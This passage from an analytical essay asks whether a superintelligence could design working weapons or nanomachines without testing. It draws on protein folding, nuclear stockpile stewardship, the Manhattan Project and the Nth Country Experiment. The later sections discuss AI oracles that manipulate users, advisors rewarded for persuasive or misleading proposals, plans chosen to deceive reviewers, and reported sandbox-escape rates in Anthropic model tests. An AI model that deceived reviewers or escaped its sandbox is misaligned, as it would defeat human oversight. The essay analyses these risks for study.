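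Yudkowsky's supporters reasonably reply, in comments on the nanobot essay, that approximations keep improving, partly through AI, and that a superintelligence might find ones decades ahead of ours. It could check a quick method against one that needs more computation, or against measurements already on the internet. It also wouldn't need to simulate a whole machine atom by atom, just as chip designers use detailed physics for a single transistor and then treat it as a simple component in a circuit of billions. When asked whether his superintelligence would need to run simulations at all, Yudkowsky replied that it would just efficiently compute each thing it needed to know.

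That may be true, but it assumes there is always an efficient way, and some problems seem to have no shortcut. Another commenter argues that an AI that has escaped onto the internet would need enormous computing power to design nanotechnology, and might need nanotechnology to get that computing power. This is less of a problem for a system that a state runs in its own data centres.

Engineers also routinely manage without exact answers. A commenter quotes Eric Drexler, the engineer who did most to develop the idea of molecular machinery, as saying that engineers look up the strength of a grade of steel in a table, or pull a sample until it breaks, rather than calculate it. They then use that figure in their calculations for a bridge. A superintelligence could do the same with any material whose strength is already in a table, but someone would have to test a sample of any new material.

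### What protein folding showed

Yudkowsky's best evidence is protein folding, about which his critics made a bad prediction. A protein is a long chain that folds into a particular shape, and for decades biologists had no reliable way to calculate the shape from the sequence of links. Theorists had even proved that, in simplified versions of the problem, finding the best shape belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient solution. Yudkowsky recalls people telling him in 2008 that a superintelligence couldn't calculate the shape. He thought this was the least likely step on the way to nanotechnology, and argued only that a superintelligence could do it for a few special proteins, chosen because they fold predictably.

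In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which is nowhere near a superintelligence, predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind contest about as accurately as laboratories measure them. Yudkowsky replied to the nanobot essay that its style of argument would have led its author to call AlphaFold impossible. He has a point, because even if a problem is provably hard in the worst case, or an exact calculation would take too long, somebody may still find a good approximation for the cases that matter.

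But DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over half a century, so its answers didn't come from physics alone. It replaced further experiments of a kind that people had already done many thousands of times. No comparable collection of data exists for nanomachines, or for most unbuilt weapons. The argument probably depends mainly on whether a superintelligence can generalise from proteins, crystals and ordinary chemistry to machinery unlike any of them. If it can, the missing data matters little. Otherwise, somebody has to make examples closer to the device.

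*Contra EY* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin*, lists things AlphaFold 2 couldn't do. The program gave a single shape for proteins that move, and it left out the metals and small molecules that many proteins need to work. Newer programs have since filled some of these gaps, so the list is no longer a good guide to the limits of calculation. The essay also argues from the history of aviation. Lockheed designed and built the P-80, an early American jet fighter, in 143 days, but it had decades of aviation to draw on. The Wright brothers took four years to fly their first aeroplane, and mass production came 23 years later. The author expects a superintelligence to face a delay like the Wrights' with nanotechnology, and so to need 30 years or more. But these examples involve human inventors, and they don't show how much of the delay came from waiting for experiments and how much from not knowing what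 to try.

### Diamond machinery in theory and in the laboratory

Yudkowsky's nanomachines would be made of diamond or something like it, because the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond are much stronger than the forces that hold a folded protein together. bhauth objects in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* that bond strength is a poor guide to the strength of an object. Measurements of thin diamond films found strengths of only 230 to 410 megapascals, and carbon fibre is stronger and costs less. A commenter agrees that most materials are at least ten times weaker than their bonds would suggest, because of the way cracks spread, but adds that nanotechnology could give a material the fine structure it needs to approach its theoretical strength, as spider silk does. Both may be right, because a calculation can correctly predict the strength of a perfect crystal without showing whether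 anyone can make one.

Yudkowsky and bhauth also disagree about why animals don't have diamond bones. Yudkowsky thinks the right combination of mutations never occurred. bhauth thinks living cells can't grow diamond because the process involves substances too reactive for them to handle. *Grey goo is unlikely* lists general limits on tiny machines that copy themselves. For example, they can't keep one spot much hotter than its surroundings, and they run short of scarce elements, as algae run short of iron.

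A collaboration led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle tried to build diamond machinery. It began in the early 2000s and planned to assemble diamond a few atoms at a time. The group hoped to finish the early stages by 2023 and have commercial "nanofactories" by 2030. Almost everyone involved worked on theory, and the group published only theory and simulations. A tool meant to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface failed four times out of five in one simulation, but succeeded every time in a later, more elaborate simulation by the group.

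An experiment could have settled the matter, but the only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, never managed to run it. In ten months the researchers obtained only a few poor images of a diamond surface, and they then switched to silicon, which is much easier to prepare. The simulations had modelled the tool, but the work on diamond ended because the surface was hard to see. A superintelligence might have foreseen this from the literature and saved the ten months by starting with silicon, but it would still have needed a laboratory to find out which simulation was right.

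Yudkowsky's forecasts have a mixed record. He was closer to the truth than his critics about proteins, but in 1999 he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 at the latest.

Drexler himself expects a long series of intermediate steps. *Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981) proposed that designing proteins would open the way to building devices with atomic precision. In a 2015 conversation with the funder Open Philanthropy, he described a sequence from simple devices made of biological molecules to mature manufacturing. His later article *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* credits AI with removing the obstacle of protein design after 40 disappointing years. He says the physical principles are straightforward but the chain of developments "remains long", with several more generations of materials and devices to come. He expects design to be the bottleneck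 and AI to determine how fast progress goes.

Drexler agrees with Yudkowsky that thinking is the scarce input, and with the critics that nobody will get there in one step. Each generation of tools is needed to make the next. Even if a superintelligence designed all the generations in an afternoon, people or machines would have to build them in order, and any surprise in an early one could spoil the later designs.

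Yudkowsky's more recent position allows for some testing. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes such engineering as mostly a cognitive challenge and offers a guess that testing need not take "all that long". It also says that a first idea for a very new and complex design will almost certainly run into problems. The supplement presents the guess as inessential to the book, whose account of a takeover doesn't rely on nanotechnology. The remaining disagreement is over whether testing would take weeks or decades, which neither side can estimate well.

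### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

For more than three decades, the United States has had to rely on calculation for its most destructive weapons. It carried out over a thousand nuclear tests between 1945 and September 1992. Since then, its weapons laboratories have maintained the warheads through the stockpile stewardship programme. Technicians take apart a sample of warheads each year to look for signs of ageing. Physicists run some of the world's largest computer simulations and carry out experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Every year the laboratory directors tell the government whether they need a nuclear test to be sure the weapons work, and they have kept saying they don't.

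Physicists can't derive everything in the simulations from theory, so they adjust the programs until the results match measurements from the old tests, recorded before 1992. With enough of this data, calculation and smaller experiments can stand in for full tests of a weapon that has already worked, including one with aging parts.

Whether the method would work for a new design is disputed. In the 2000s the government proposed a Reliable Replacement Warhead. Supporters argued that designers could avoid testing it if they stayed close to proven designs and allowed wider margins for error. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, reviewed the plan in 2007 and found that the laboratories could not yet be sure of certifying the warhead without a test. Congress ended the program's funding. For the next new warhead, the W93, officials promise that the nuclear components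 will be based on previously tested designs. A superintelligence that wanted to be confident in a weapon without testing it might also stay close to tested designs, which would make the weapon less novel.

Wide margins for error can sometimes make a full test unnecessary, even for a new design. In 1945 scientists at Los Alamos trusted the simpler of their two bomb designs so much that the United States used it in war without a full test, and it worked. They did not trust the more complicated design, so they tested it in New Mexico first. Both designs relied on two years of laboratory measurements.

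Simulations can be unreliable in conditions that haven't been tested, as the National Ignition Facility in California showed. The stewardship programme built it to study fusion with very large lasers, and simulations suggested that it would reach ignition, where fusion releases more energy than the lasers deliver, by about 2012. The physicists who made the early forecasts were among the best in the world at this kind of calculation, but the facility fell well short. It only succeeded in December 2022, after years of experiments had shown what the simulations left out. Forecasts had improved by then, and before the successful shot a machine-learning model that combined simulations with results from earlier shots put the chance of ignition at more than 70%. A superintelligence might have found the missing effects sooner, but some of them came from tiny flaws in the fuel capsules, which have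 to be measured.

### How often do AI designs work when first made?

Recent results from medicine and materials science give some idea of how often a design works the first time someone makes it. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery reported on Chai-2, an AI model that designs antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to recognise foreign substances. The company tested up to 20 designs against each of 52 target molecules. About 16% of the designs attached to their target, and 26 of the targets had at least one design that did. BindCraft, an academic program for designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, had success rates between 10% and 100% depending on the target, according to its developers' 2025 paper in *Nature*.

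These are very good results by the standards of a few years earlier, when researchers often had to screen thousands of candidates. But the test was only whether the protein sticks to its target, which is a long way from a working medicine. The failures at Chai also weren't independent. If every design had had a separate 16% chance, 20 designs would have produced at least one success for about 97% of the targets:

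$$1 - 0.84^{20} \approx 0.97$$

The actual figure was 50%. The model evidently worked well for some targets and hardly at all for others, and making more designs for a target where it works badly may achieve little.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that its AI model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. This claim is harder to evaluate. According to *The New York Times*, a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude built on other people's experiments, which is useful but doesn't replace them. Outsiders also can't work out a success rate from one discovery, because they don't know how many other ideas failed.

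In materials science, Microsoft's MatterGen proposes new crystals with properties that the user specifies. In a 2025 paper, its developers reported making one of them, and its resistance to compression came within 20% of the target. An automated laboratory in Berkeley claimed in 2023 to have made 41 of 58 compounds that computers had predicted. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that none of the 41 was new. In about two thirds of the cases, they thought, the computers had predicted an orderly arrangement of atoms, but the real material was a disordered mixture that chemists already knew. A better simulation could avoid that kind of mistake, but chemists needed measurements on real samples to notice it.

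All of these are single molecules or simple materials, but a weapon has many parts that have to work together. If a device has $n$ new parts, and each independently has a probability $p$ of behaving as calculated, the whole device works first time with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.99$, that is 37% for 100 parts and 0.004% for 1,000. Designers can do much better by adding spare parts, leaving margins and using components that other people have already tested. They can also build 20 versions at once and keep the one that works, which is cheap for proteins but too expensive for submarines.

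Computer chips show how hard it can be to get the first build right, even with familiar parts. Engineers simulate a chip more thoroughly than almost any other product before a factory makes it. But in a 2024 survey by Wilson Research Group for the software company Siemens EDA, only 14% of projects had a chip that was right the first time. The most common cause was a mistake in the logic rather than unexpected physics. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a lot of human trial and error only makes up for carelessness, and a superintelligence would presumably make far fewer such mistakes. When it did make one, it would still have to wait for the corrected chip, which takes 14 to 24 weeks to go through the factory, according to an engineer quoted in *Contra EY*.

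## Would a design be enough for people to build from?

Even if a superintelligence could calculate a design that worked the first time, people would still have to build it. The design's value to them depends on how much work it saves and whether they have the skill to do the rest. The atomic bomb is the most useful case to study because historians have detailed accounts of its costs.

### What the Manhattan Project paid for

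The United States had spent about $1.9 billion on the bomb by the end of 1945. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down the spending by site, using figures from the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission.

| Site or purpose | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (uranium plants) | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium plant) | $390 million | 21% |
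| Special materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (weapon design) | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy-water plants | $27 million | 1% |

Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, estimates that about 80% of the project's spending went to plants for making nuclear material. A perfect weapon design in 1942 could have saved at most the cost of Los Alamos and the separate research budget, which together made up less than 8%. It might not have saved much time either, because design work and plant construction overlapped. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, writes that after a year of operating its plants, the United States had only enough uranium for the one bomb it dropped on Hiroshima.

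These figures understate what a superintelligent adviser could have contributed. The planners didn't know which way of making the material would work best, so they paid for several at once. They built the heavy-water plants as a backup and hardly used the heavy water during the war. An adviser who knew the best method could have told them to build only that kind of plant, which might have saved hundreds of millions of dollars. But most of that saving would have come from advice about factories, and the government would still have needed a very large one.

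Wellerstein also finds that nearly three quarters of the project's cost went on plant and the rest on running it. He argues that the project was at least as much industrial as scientific. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that without scientists there would have been no bomb, but "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." Wellerstein argues that the need for industry explains why Germany never came close to a bomb. Its physicists were not far behind in their understanding, but it never started an industrial programme.

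### The Nth Country Experiment

By the mid-1960s, designing a bomb took little effort. In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified publications. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. None of them had worked on weapons before. The laboratory wanted to know how hard the task would be for an "Nth country", the next state that might want a bomb.

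The managers carefully kept the three isolated, according to the National Security Archive (2025), which published the declassified parts of the records. The three could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody could give anything away by their expression. The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took nearly three, with only about three person-years of effort. It ended in April 1967 with a "hypothetical test" of the finished design.

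Dobson and Selden then spent months briefing officials around the country without knowing whether their weapon would have worked. After their last briefing at Livermore, James Frank, an experienced weapons designer who edited the report on the experiment, told them the weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

That verdict rests on expert review of a paper design. Most of the report is still classified, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The plan apparently contained enough engineering detail for a machine shop to work from, but nobody built the weapon. The three also assumed that their imaginary country already had laboratories, workshops and explosives plants, and they did not have to produce any nuclear material. The report estimates that plants to make the material would have cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run,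 with several hundred staff. Even at $100,000 per person-year, far more than a young physicist earned in the 1960s, the design would have cost only 0.5% as much as building the plants.

When officials asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank thought not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The three also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they could read two decades of published research that the Los Alamos scientists lacked. A superintelligence's design for an existing weapon would therefore save a capable state only a few years of work by a few good people. A design for a wholly new kind of weapon could be worth much more, because nobody could work it out from published research, but its recipients would have less experience building anything similar.

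### Skills that plans leave out

In the same briefings, Frank criticised the popular post-war belief that the atomic bomb had a secret that would fit on a few sheets of paper. Stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, he said, but most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to transfer. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) developed this into a general argument that nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge. If everyone with the skill died without training successors, they argue, a later generation would have to reinvent the bomb rather than simply copy it.

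Their main evidence comes from states that tried to copy the American atomic bomb. According to their article for *The Independent*, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Soviet scientists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave them top priority, yet they needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain, which had sent scientists to Los Alamos, also tried to copy the American bomb. It took longer than the original project and ended up with a noticeably different design.

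The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Soviet Union also had to create a nuclear industry after a devastating war. If making the material would have taken most of the four years anyway, we can infer little about skill from the delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that building the industry was a massive effort, but they say that Fuchs's information also left many problems of bomb design unsolved.

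Dennis describes a failure at Livermore that avoids some of this difficulty. When the laboratory opened in 1952, its designers had access to everything that Los Alamos had written down, and the United States already had a nuclear industry. Their first two tests still failed, and one explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. Dennis adds that the newcomers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar designs and materials, so inexperience was not the only cause. This makes the case more relevant to a superintelligence, which would presumably propose unfamiliar designs too. However, Livermore's staff had drawn up the designs themselves, and a superintelligence might have made fewer design mistakes.

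Pakistan may have received even more help than the Soviet Union. Press reports claim that in 1982 China gave it blueprints and enough uranium for two bombs. Dennis is cautious about these reports, but he thinks the help made very little difference to how quickly Pakistan developed its own weapon, because its engineers still had to learn how to build one.

The Nth Country Experiment seems to contradict all this, because Dobson and Selden produced a design without a professional's training. Dennis writes that an American laboratory needs about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that the country had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War. But Dobson and Selden needed just one bulky design that would probably work, while a professional has to judge how a small change will affect a compact weapon already near its limits. MacKenzie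 and Spinardi allow that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly. The experiment also stopped before anyone machined a part, and that step would have required much of the tacit knowledge.

A superintelligence could plausibly supply the designer's judgement. American designers insisted to MacKenzie and Spinardi that their computer programs had not made human judgement unnecessary, but those programs only calculated what the designers asked them to. Machinists, chemists and assemblers are harder to replace with advice, because much of their skill is manual.

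Dennis thinks a shortage of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower and more expensive but probably doesn't stop it. Over time, manufacturers also make equipment that takes less skill to use. In the 1930s, a laboratory that wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, generally had to hire someone who had worked with its inventor in Berkeley. Today a company can buy an accelerator and train its staff to use it. A superintelligence might shorten this process by designing tools and procedures that require less skill, or by choosing a weapon that suits the available workers, although new tools would take time to make.

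### Why money and documents were not enough

Poor organisation can hold back a weapons programme as much as a lack of skill. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University spent more than a decade studying why biological weapons programmes achieved so little for the money. Her 2014 book, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, covers the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and extends an article with the same main title (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012). *Barriers to Bioweapons* argues that collecting the information and expertise doesn't guarantee success, because results also depend on management, how the work is organised and relations among the people doing it.

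*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) describes what went wrong in the American, Soviet and Iraqi programmes. The American programme had research, production and test facilities and lasted nearly three decades, but officials kept reorganising it and it never produced a weapon that suited the armed forces. In the Soviet Union, rigid planning and secrecy encouraged staff to follow the correct procedure even when it didn't work, and sometimes to fake results. Both countries suffered long delays and repeated failures when they moved work between sites, because particular teams held much of the knowledge. Iraq replaced professional scientists with party loyalists.

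One of the reviewers, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, recommends the book but objects that it never defines success. A programme can fail to give an army a dependable battlefield weapon and still be able to kill a great many civilians. He points to a 1979 leak from a Soviet facility that might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the town. He also asks how the Soviet programme accomplished anything if its organisation was as bad as the book claims. These objections make the history less reassuring, but they don't cast much doubt on the finding that written knowledge was insufficient.

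An AI adviser seems well suited to overcoming some of the obstacles. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that technicians usually modify standard procedures and seldom write the changes down. An AI that observed every team could keep a complete record and explain to one site what had worked at another. It could also coordinate a large programme better than a committee. Advice might not overcome political obstacles, though. A dictator who promotes loyal incompetents and punishes bad news has had good advice available before, and might ignore it from an AI too. An AI that gave the orders could avoid some of these mistakes, if the dictator let it.

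### A trial with novices

A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (February 2026) measured how much an AI adviser helped people with no laboratory experience. The 153 participants attempted a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, while the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). One more completion in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal.

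The researchers also pooled the results for individual tasks, which more people completed. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a modest reduction in success to a large increase.

A trial this small would probably have missed even a big effect on the full sequence. If AI had doubled the true completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance. The trial is better evidence about whether written information is enough. In the comparison group, 71 of the 76 people failed to finish even though they could use the whole internet. Some may have lacked time or determination, but the result fits the historical cases, where a full set of documents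 was also not enough.

It can't settle how much a later system could teach. AI models have improved greatly since mid-2025, and a superintelligence would be much better still at noticing what a learner had misunderstood. A state would also assign trained technicians rather than novices, and they might need advice on only one unfamiliar step and would know when something looked wrong. Above all, a novice has to notice a problem and describe it before an adviser can help, and beginners are bad at both. More capable models would help with this only if they could see the work or asked the right questions.

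### Workers with cameras and earpieces

MacKenzie and Spinardi write that even an experienced scientist sometimes needs face-to-face instruction or long trial and error to repeat a delicate procedure. An AI could offer something close to face-to-face instruction by watching through a camera, speaking through an earpiece and correcting each mistake as it happened, so it would not need to put everything into a document beforehand. This is AI-directed human labour, and it greatly weakens the argument from blueprints.

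People can do surprisingly well under spoken instruction. In May 2022 the pilot of a small plane over Florida fell ill, and a passenger who had never flown landed it safely while an air traffic controller talked him through the steps. But the controller was also a flight instructor who knew what landing a plane involved, and nobody would have comparable experience with a new weapon.

How much an AI could pass on in this way depends on why the knowledge is tacit. The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three reasons, which Commoncog summarises. Some knowledge stays unwritten because the people who have it may not know how to explain it or may prefer to keep it to themselves. An AI could learn much of this by observing experts, and then explain it to everyone else. Other knowledge is bodily, like a tennis stroke. A coach can shorten the learning, but the player still has to practise, and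 so would a welder taught by a superintelligence. The third kind of knowledge belongs to a group and its surroundings. No single worker could learn it from an earpiece, so an AI might have to direct the whole group to reproduce it.

The AI would also need information that a camera can't provide, such as how hard a hand is pressing or whether a screw feels loose. The worker could describe these sensations, but probably not very precisely. Instruments could measure force, heat or vibration directly, and might detect things no human could feel, but someone would first have to fit them to the tools.

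In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written a lot about robots, disagree about how hard it would be for AI to acquire such skills. Lee asks Cotra to imagine that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things that aren't in the textbooks, such as which settings a machine needs to avoid a particular fault. An AI that had read every textbook would lack this knowledge too.

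Cotra answers that AI companies would already have trained their systems on these skills, since automating a Taiwanese technician's work would be profitable. She also argues that a sufficiently intelligent system could work the skills out by reading the textbooks and improving through trial and error, wasting few experiments.

Lee questions whether the profit would be so large, because chip factories have presumably automated most of their routine work already and might not run much faster without the remaining staff. Cotra replies that the money would come from opening more factories, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC isn't adding enough capacity to meet AI companies' demand for chips. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable. He suspects that the difficulty of moving Taiwanese expertise to other countries may be holding them back. If so, that expertise would be even more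 valuable to an AI company.

Training on existing skills seems a good answer for chips, as long as the technicians are still at work and somebody is recording them. It is less convincing for the rest of the supply chain, because AI production depends on thousands of components from earlier stages, where their interviewer, Clara Collier, points out there may be less incentive to automate. Many weapons also depend on obscure suppliers. Nobody can record the skills needed for a weapon that no one has built, so a new type would have to rely on Cotra's other answer, trial and error under a superintelligence. That might be very efficient, but it would still use up machine time and spoil some parts.

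Lee himself finds the camera-and-earpiece arrangement plausible. He expects that AI could run a society this way, if people were willing, a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. Cotra suggests that, with enough automation, a thousand people doing unskilled physical work might be enough to sustain a population of AIs. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because the jobs are scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. A single weapons programme needs far fewer people than a society does, although its suppliers also need people on site. Lee also doubts that people would put up with being told exactly what to do all day, and hopes they wouldn't.

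### Could AI direction raise output tenfold?

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar have tried to estimate how much people could produce under AI direction. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), they imagine manual workers carrying phones with cameras and microphones. The AI advises each worker in real time, uses the recordings to improve whole factories, and adjusts the plans of large projects as it sees how the work is going. They arrive at a rise in physical output of about tenfold, from three factors:

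$$2 \times 3 \times 2 = 12 \approx 10$$

The first factor of 2 comes from better workers. American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and studies within firms find that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. If AI brought everyone up to the level of the best, output would roughly double. The factor of 3 comes from better firms, since the top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. The last factor of 2 comes from extra workers. Davidson and Hadshar expect many office workers to move to manual jobs once AI takes over office work.

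They call the work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. The total is very sensitive to the inputs, and would be only 3.4 if each factor were 1.5. The factors may also overlap. A top firm is probably productive partly because it employs the best workers, so the estimate may count their skill twice. Some of a top firm's advantage comes from newer machines or a better product, which its competitors can't get from advice alone.

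The extra workers would need something to work with. Twice as many machinists don't make twice as many parts if they have to share the same lathes. Economists often assume that, with the amount of machinery fixed, output grows roughly as the 0.6 power of labour. If that applied here, the fourfold gain from better and more numerous workers would raise output by only

$$4^{0.6} \approx 2.3$$

With the factor of three for better firms, the total would be about 7, which would still be an enormous change. However, averages for the whole economy may be a poor guide to weapons plants, which already employ highly skilled people on some jobs. An AI can probably teach an inexperienced warehouse worker more than it can teach an expert titanium welder. Retrained office workers might be useful for assembling drones, but they would not be ready to weld a submarine hull in their first month. Davidson and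 Hadshar also recognise that the pace would depend on regulation and how readily people adapted.

Building ten times as many weapons is also different from finishing one in a tenth of the time. AI direction could shorten a single project by preventing mistakes and making sure parts and people arrive when needed. But a state could raise its output just by building more copies at once. With ten identical shipyards instead of one, it would get ten submarines in the time it now takes to build one, but the first would still take just as long.

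## Would a system hand over its designs, and could people check them?

People can build a weapon designed by a superintelligence only if the system gives them a plan or tells them what to do. The developers of an obedient system could have it stop at a set of drawings, or connect it to a factory and let it build the weapon itself.

### Design as a service

The nanotechnology engineer Eric Drexler gives the fullest account of a superintelligence that only designs. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a bridge. One service develops new services, so the collection could eventually do anything a single general-purpose agent could. Some services might be agents, but in a 2018 EA Global talk of the same name, Drexler said that agents "are not central, they are products".

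Drexler uses engineering design as his main example of a planning task. A customer describes what she wants in ordinary language, with sketches if they help. The system turns this into a technical specification and checks it with her. It then generates candidate designs, simulates them, scores them against the specification, and saves useful ideas for later projects. Finally, it explains its proposals, and people decide what to build. If the customer is an air force and the product is a fighter, the system is acting as an adviser on weapons.

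He argues that such a system would have no reason to take over the factory, because none of its components has the task of improving itself or changing the world at large. Developers keep the components that do their task best. Anything else a component did would use up time and computing power, so selection should tend to remove it. This seems right for waste that developers can measure, but selection is less likely to remove behaviour that uses very little of either, or that raises the component's scores.

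Advice can go wrong in this way. Let $V(a)$ be the value of a proposal $a$ if the customer adopts it, and $P(a)$ the probability that she does. Developers could train the system to find either

$$\max_a P(a)\,V(a) \quad \text{or} \quad \max_a V(a)$$

Suppose one design is worth 10 but has a 50% chance of being accepted, and another is worth 6 with a 95% chance. A system rewarded for actual results would propose the worse design, because its expected value is 5.7 rather than 5. The system would do even better by describing the better design misleadingly, so that the customer was sure to accept it. Drexler prefers that developers judge each proposal as if the customer had already accepted it, so the system gets no reward for persuasion. He admits that competition could undermine this, because developers whose systems make the most appealing proposals may sell the most. Defence contractors already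 have the same incentive to make their proposals appealing.

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) considers a single superintelligent system that acts on the world only by answering questions. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, Bostrom was the first to call this an oracle, and the paper covers physical isolation, which questions may be safe to ask, and the risk that the oracle manipulates the people it talks to. The paper concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

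Answers can have large effects if people act on them. A government that asks an oracle for a better missile and follows its answer for five years gives the oracle a lot of influence over factories that the oracle can't control directly. Drexler cites Bostrom's warning that an oracle might recruit people as unwitting tools. The oracle would then be acting as a director, though nobody had chosen to give it that role.

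Both proposals treat handing over plans as a decision about how to organise AI. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler thought his model fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed in ways he hadn't anticipated. But today's systems don't always stay within their boundaries. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to confine a program. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement in about five months, but the rate is still too high for a system that is supposed only to answer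 questions.

### The pressure to skip human review

Even if developers can keep a system in an advisory role, they might not want to, because a company that waits for its engineers to approve every step could lose to one that doesn't. Drexler accepts this for what he calls tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, where a person is too slow. He doesn't think it applies to strategy, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a leader to choose from. A leader can also approve a plan in advance when the response must be very fast, as American presidents have done with nuclear retaliation.

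He adds that a leader short of time could scan the options and make a gut choice. The decision would formally be hers, but she would have little control over it if the AI wrote every option and description. She could reject them all, but she would need another source of advice to know when to do so.

Human review slows a weapons programme proportionally more when the physical work is short. In the ten-year programme used earlier to illustrate Amdahl's law, very fast thinking brings the total down to just over six years. A three-month human review of the finished design would add about 4%. A government would be foolish to skip it to save time, especially as the review might catch a mistake that would cause years of delay. But if instant thinking cuts a drone's six-week redesign cycle to four weeks, a one-week review loses half of the time saved. People will therefore probably give up detailed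 review of software and small drones long before they give it up for submarines.

In software, the amount of work can quickly exceed what people can review. In November 2026, Anthropic described how an engineer had asked Claude Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system. According to TechRadar's *It feels like working with another staff-level engineer*, more than 1,000 agents wrote, tested and reviewed the code over eight days. If 1,000 agents worked around the clock, they did 192,000 hours of work. A person who could check it in a twentieth of that time would still need almost five years of full-time work. The same article quotes an engineer at Shopify who trusts the model to finish a task "with little intervention". This is a customer's praise in a product launch, but the attitude is probably common, and it is sensible enough for a prototype that nobody depends on.

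An owner may also want something no bounded service provides. Someone who wants to make as much money as possible by any legal means would find it easier to give one agent that goal than to commission a thousand services and choose among their proposals.

### Is checking easier than inventing?

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that giving people the final decision would not make a superintelligence's plans safe. A plan's effects depend on a large world that people only partly understand, and the system would have considered possibilities that the reviewers never thought of. People who could foresee everything a plan would do could probably have come up with something like it themselves. A system that wanted to deceive the reviewers could also choose a plan that looked good to them.

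The usual reply is that checking is much easier than inventing. Paul Christiano argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this holds across most research. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which he announced in June 1993. Within months, reviewers found a serious gap, although none of them could have produced the proof. Wiles and a former student repaired the gap in 1994.

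Whether the reply works for weapons depends on what people need to check. A single successful flight shows that an aircraft can fly, but to show that it has no dangerous flaw, engineers have to rule out failures in all weather, at every age and after any misuse. Yudkowsky's argument is mostly about the second kind of check.

### Proofs and torpedoes

Mathematicians can check a proof without trusting its author, however clever the author is and whatever it wants. The author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a fairly small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

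AI has made it much faster to convert proofs into checkable form. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that 1,000 Fable agents did this for an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A human-led project with a similar aim started in 2024 with five years of funding.

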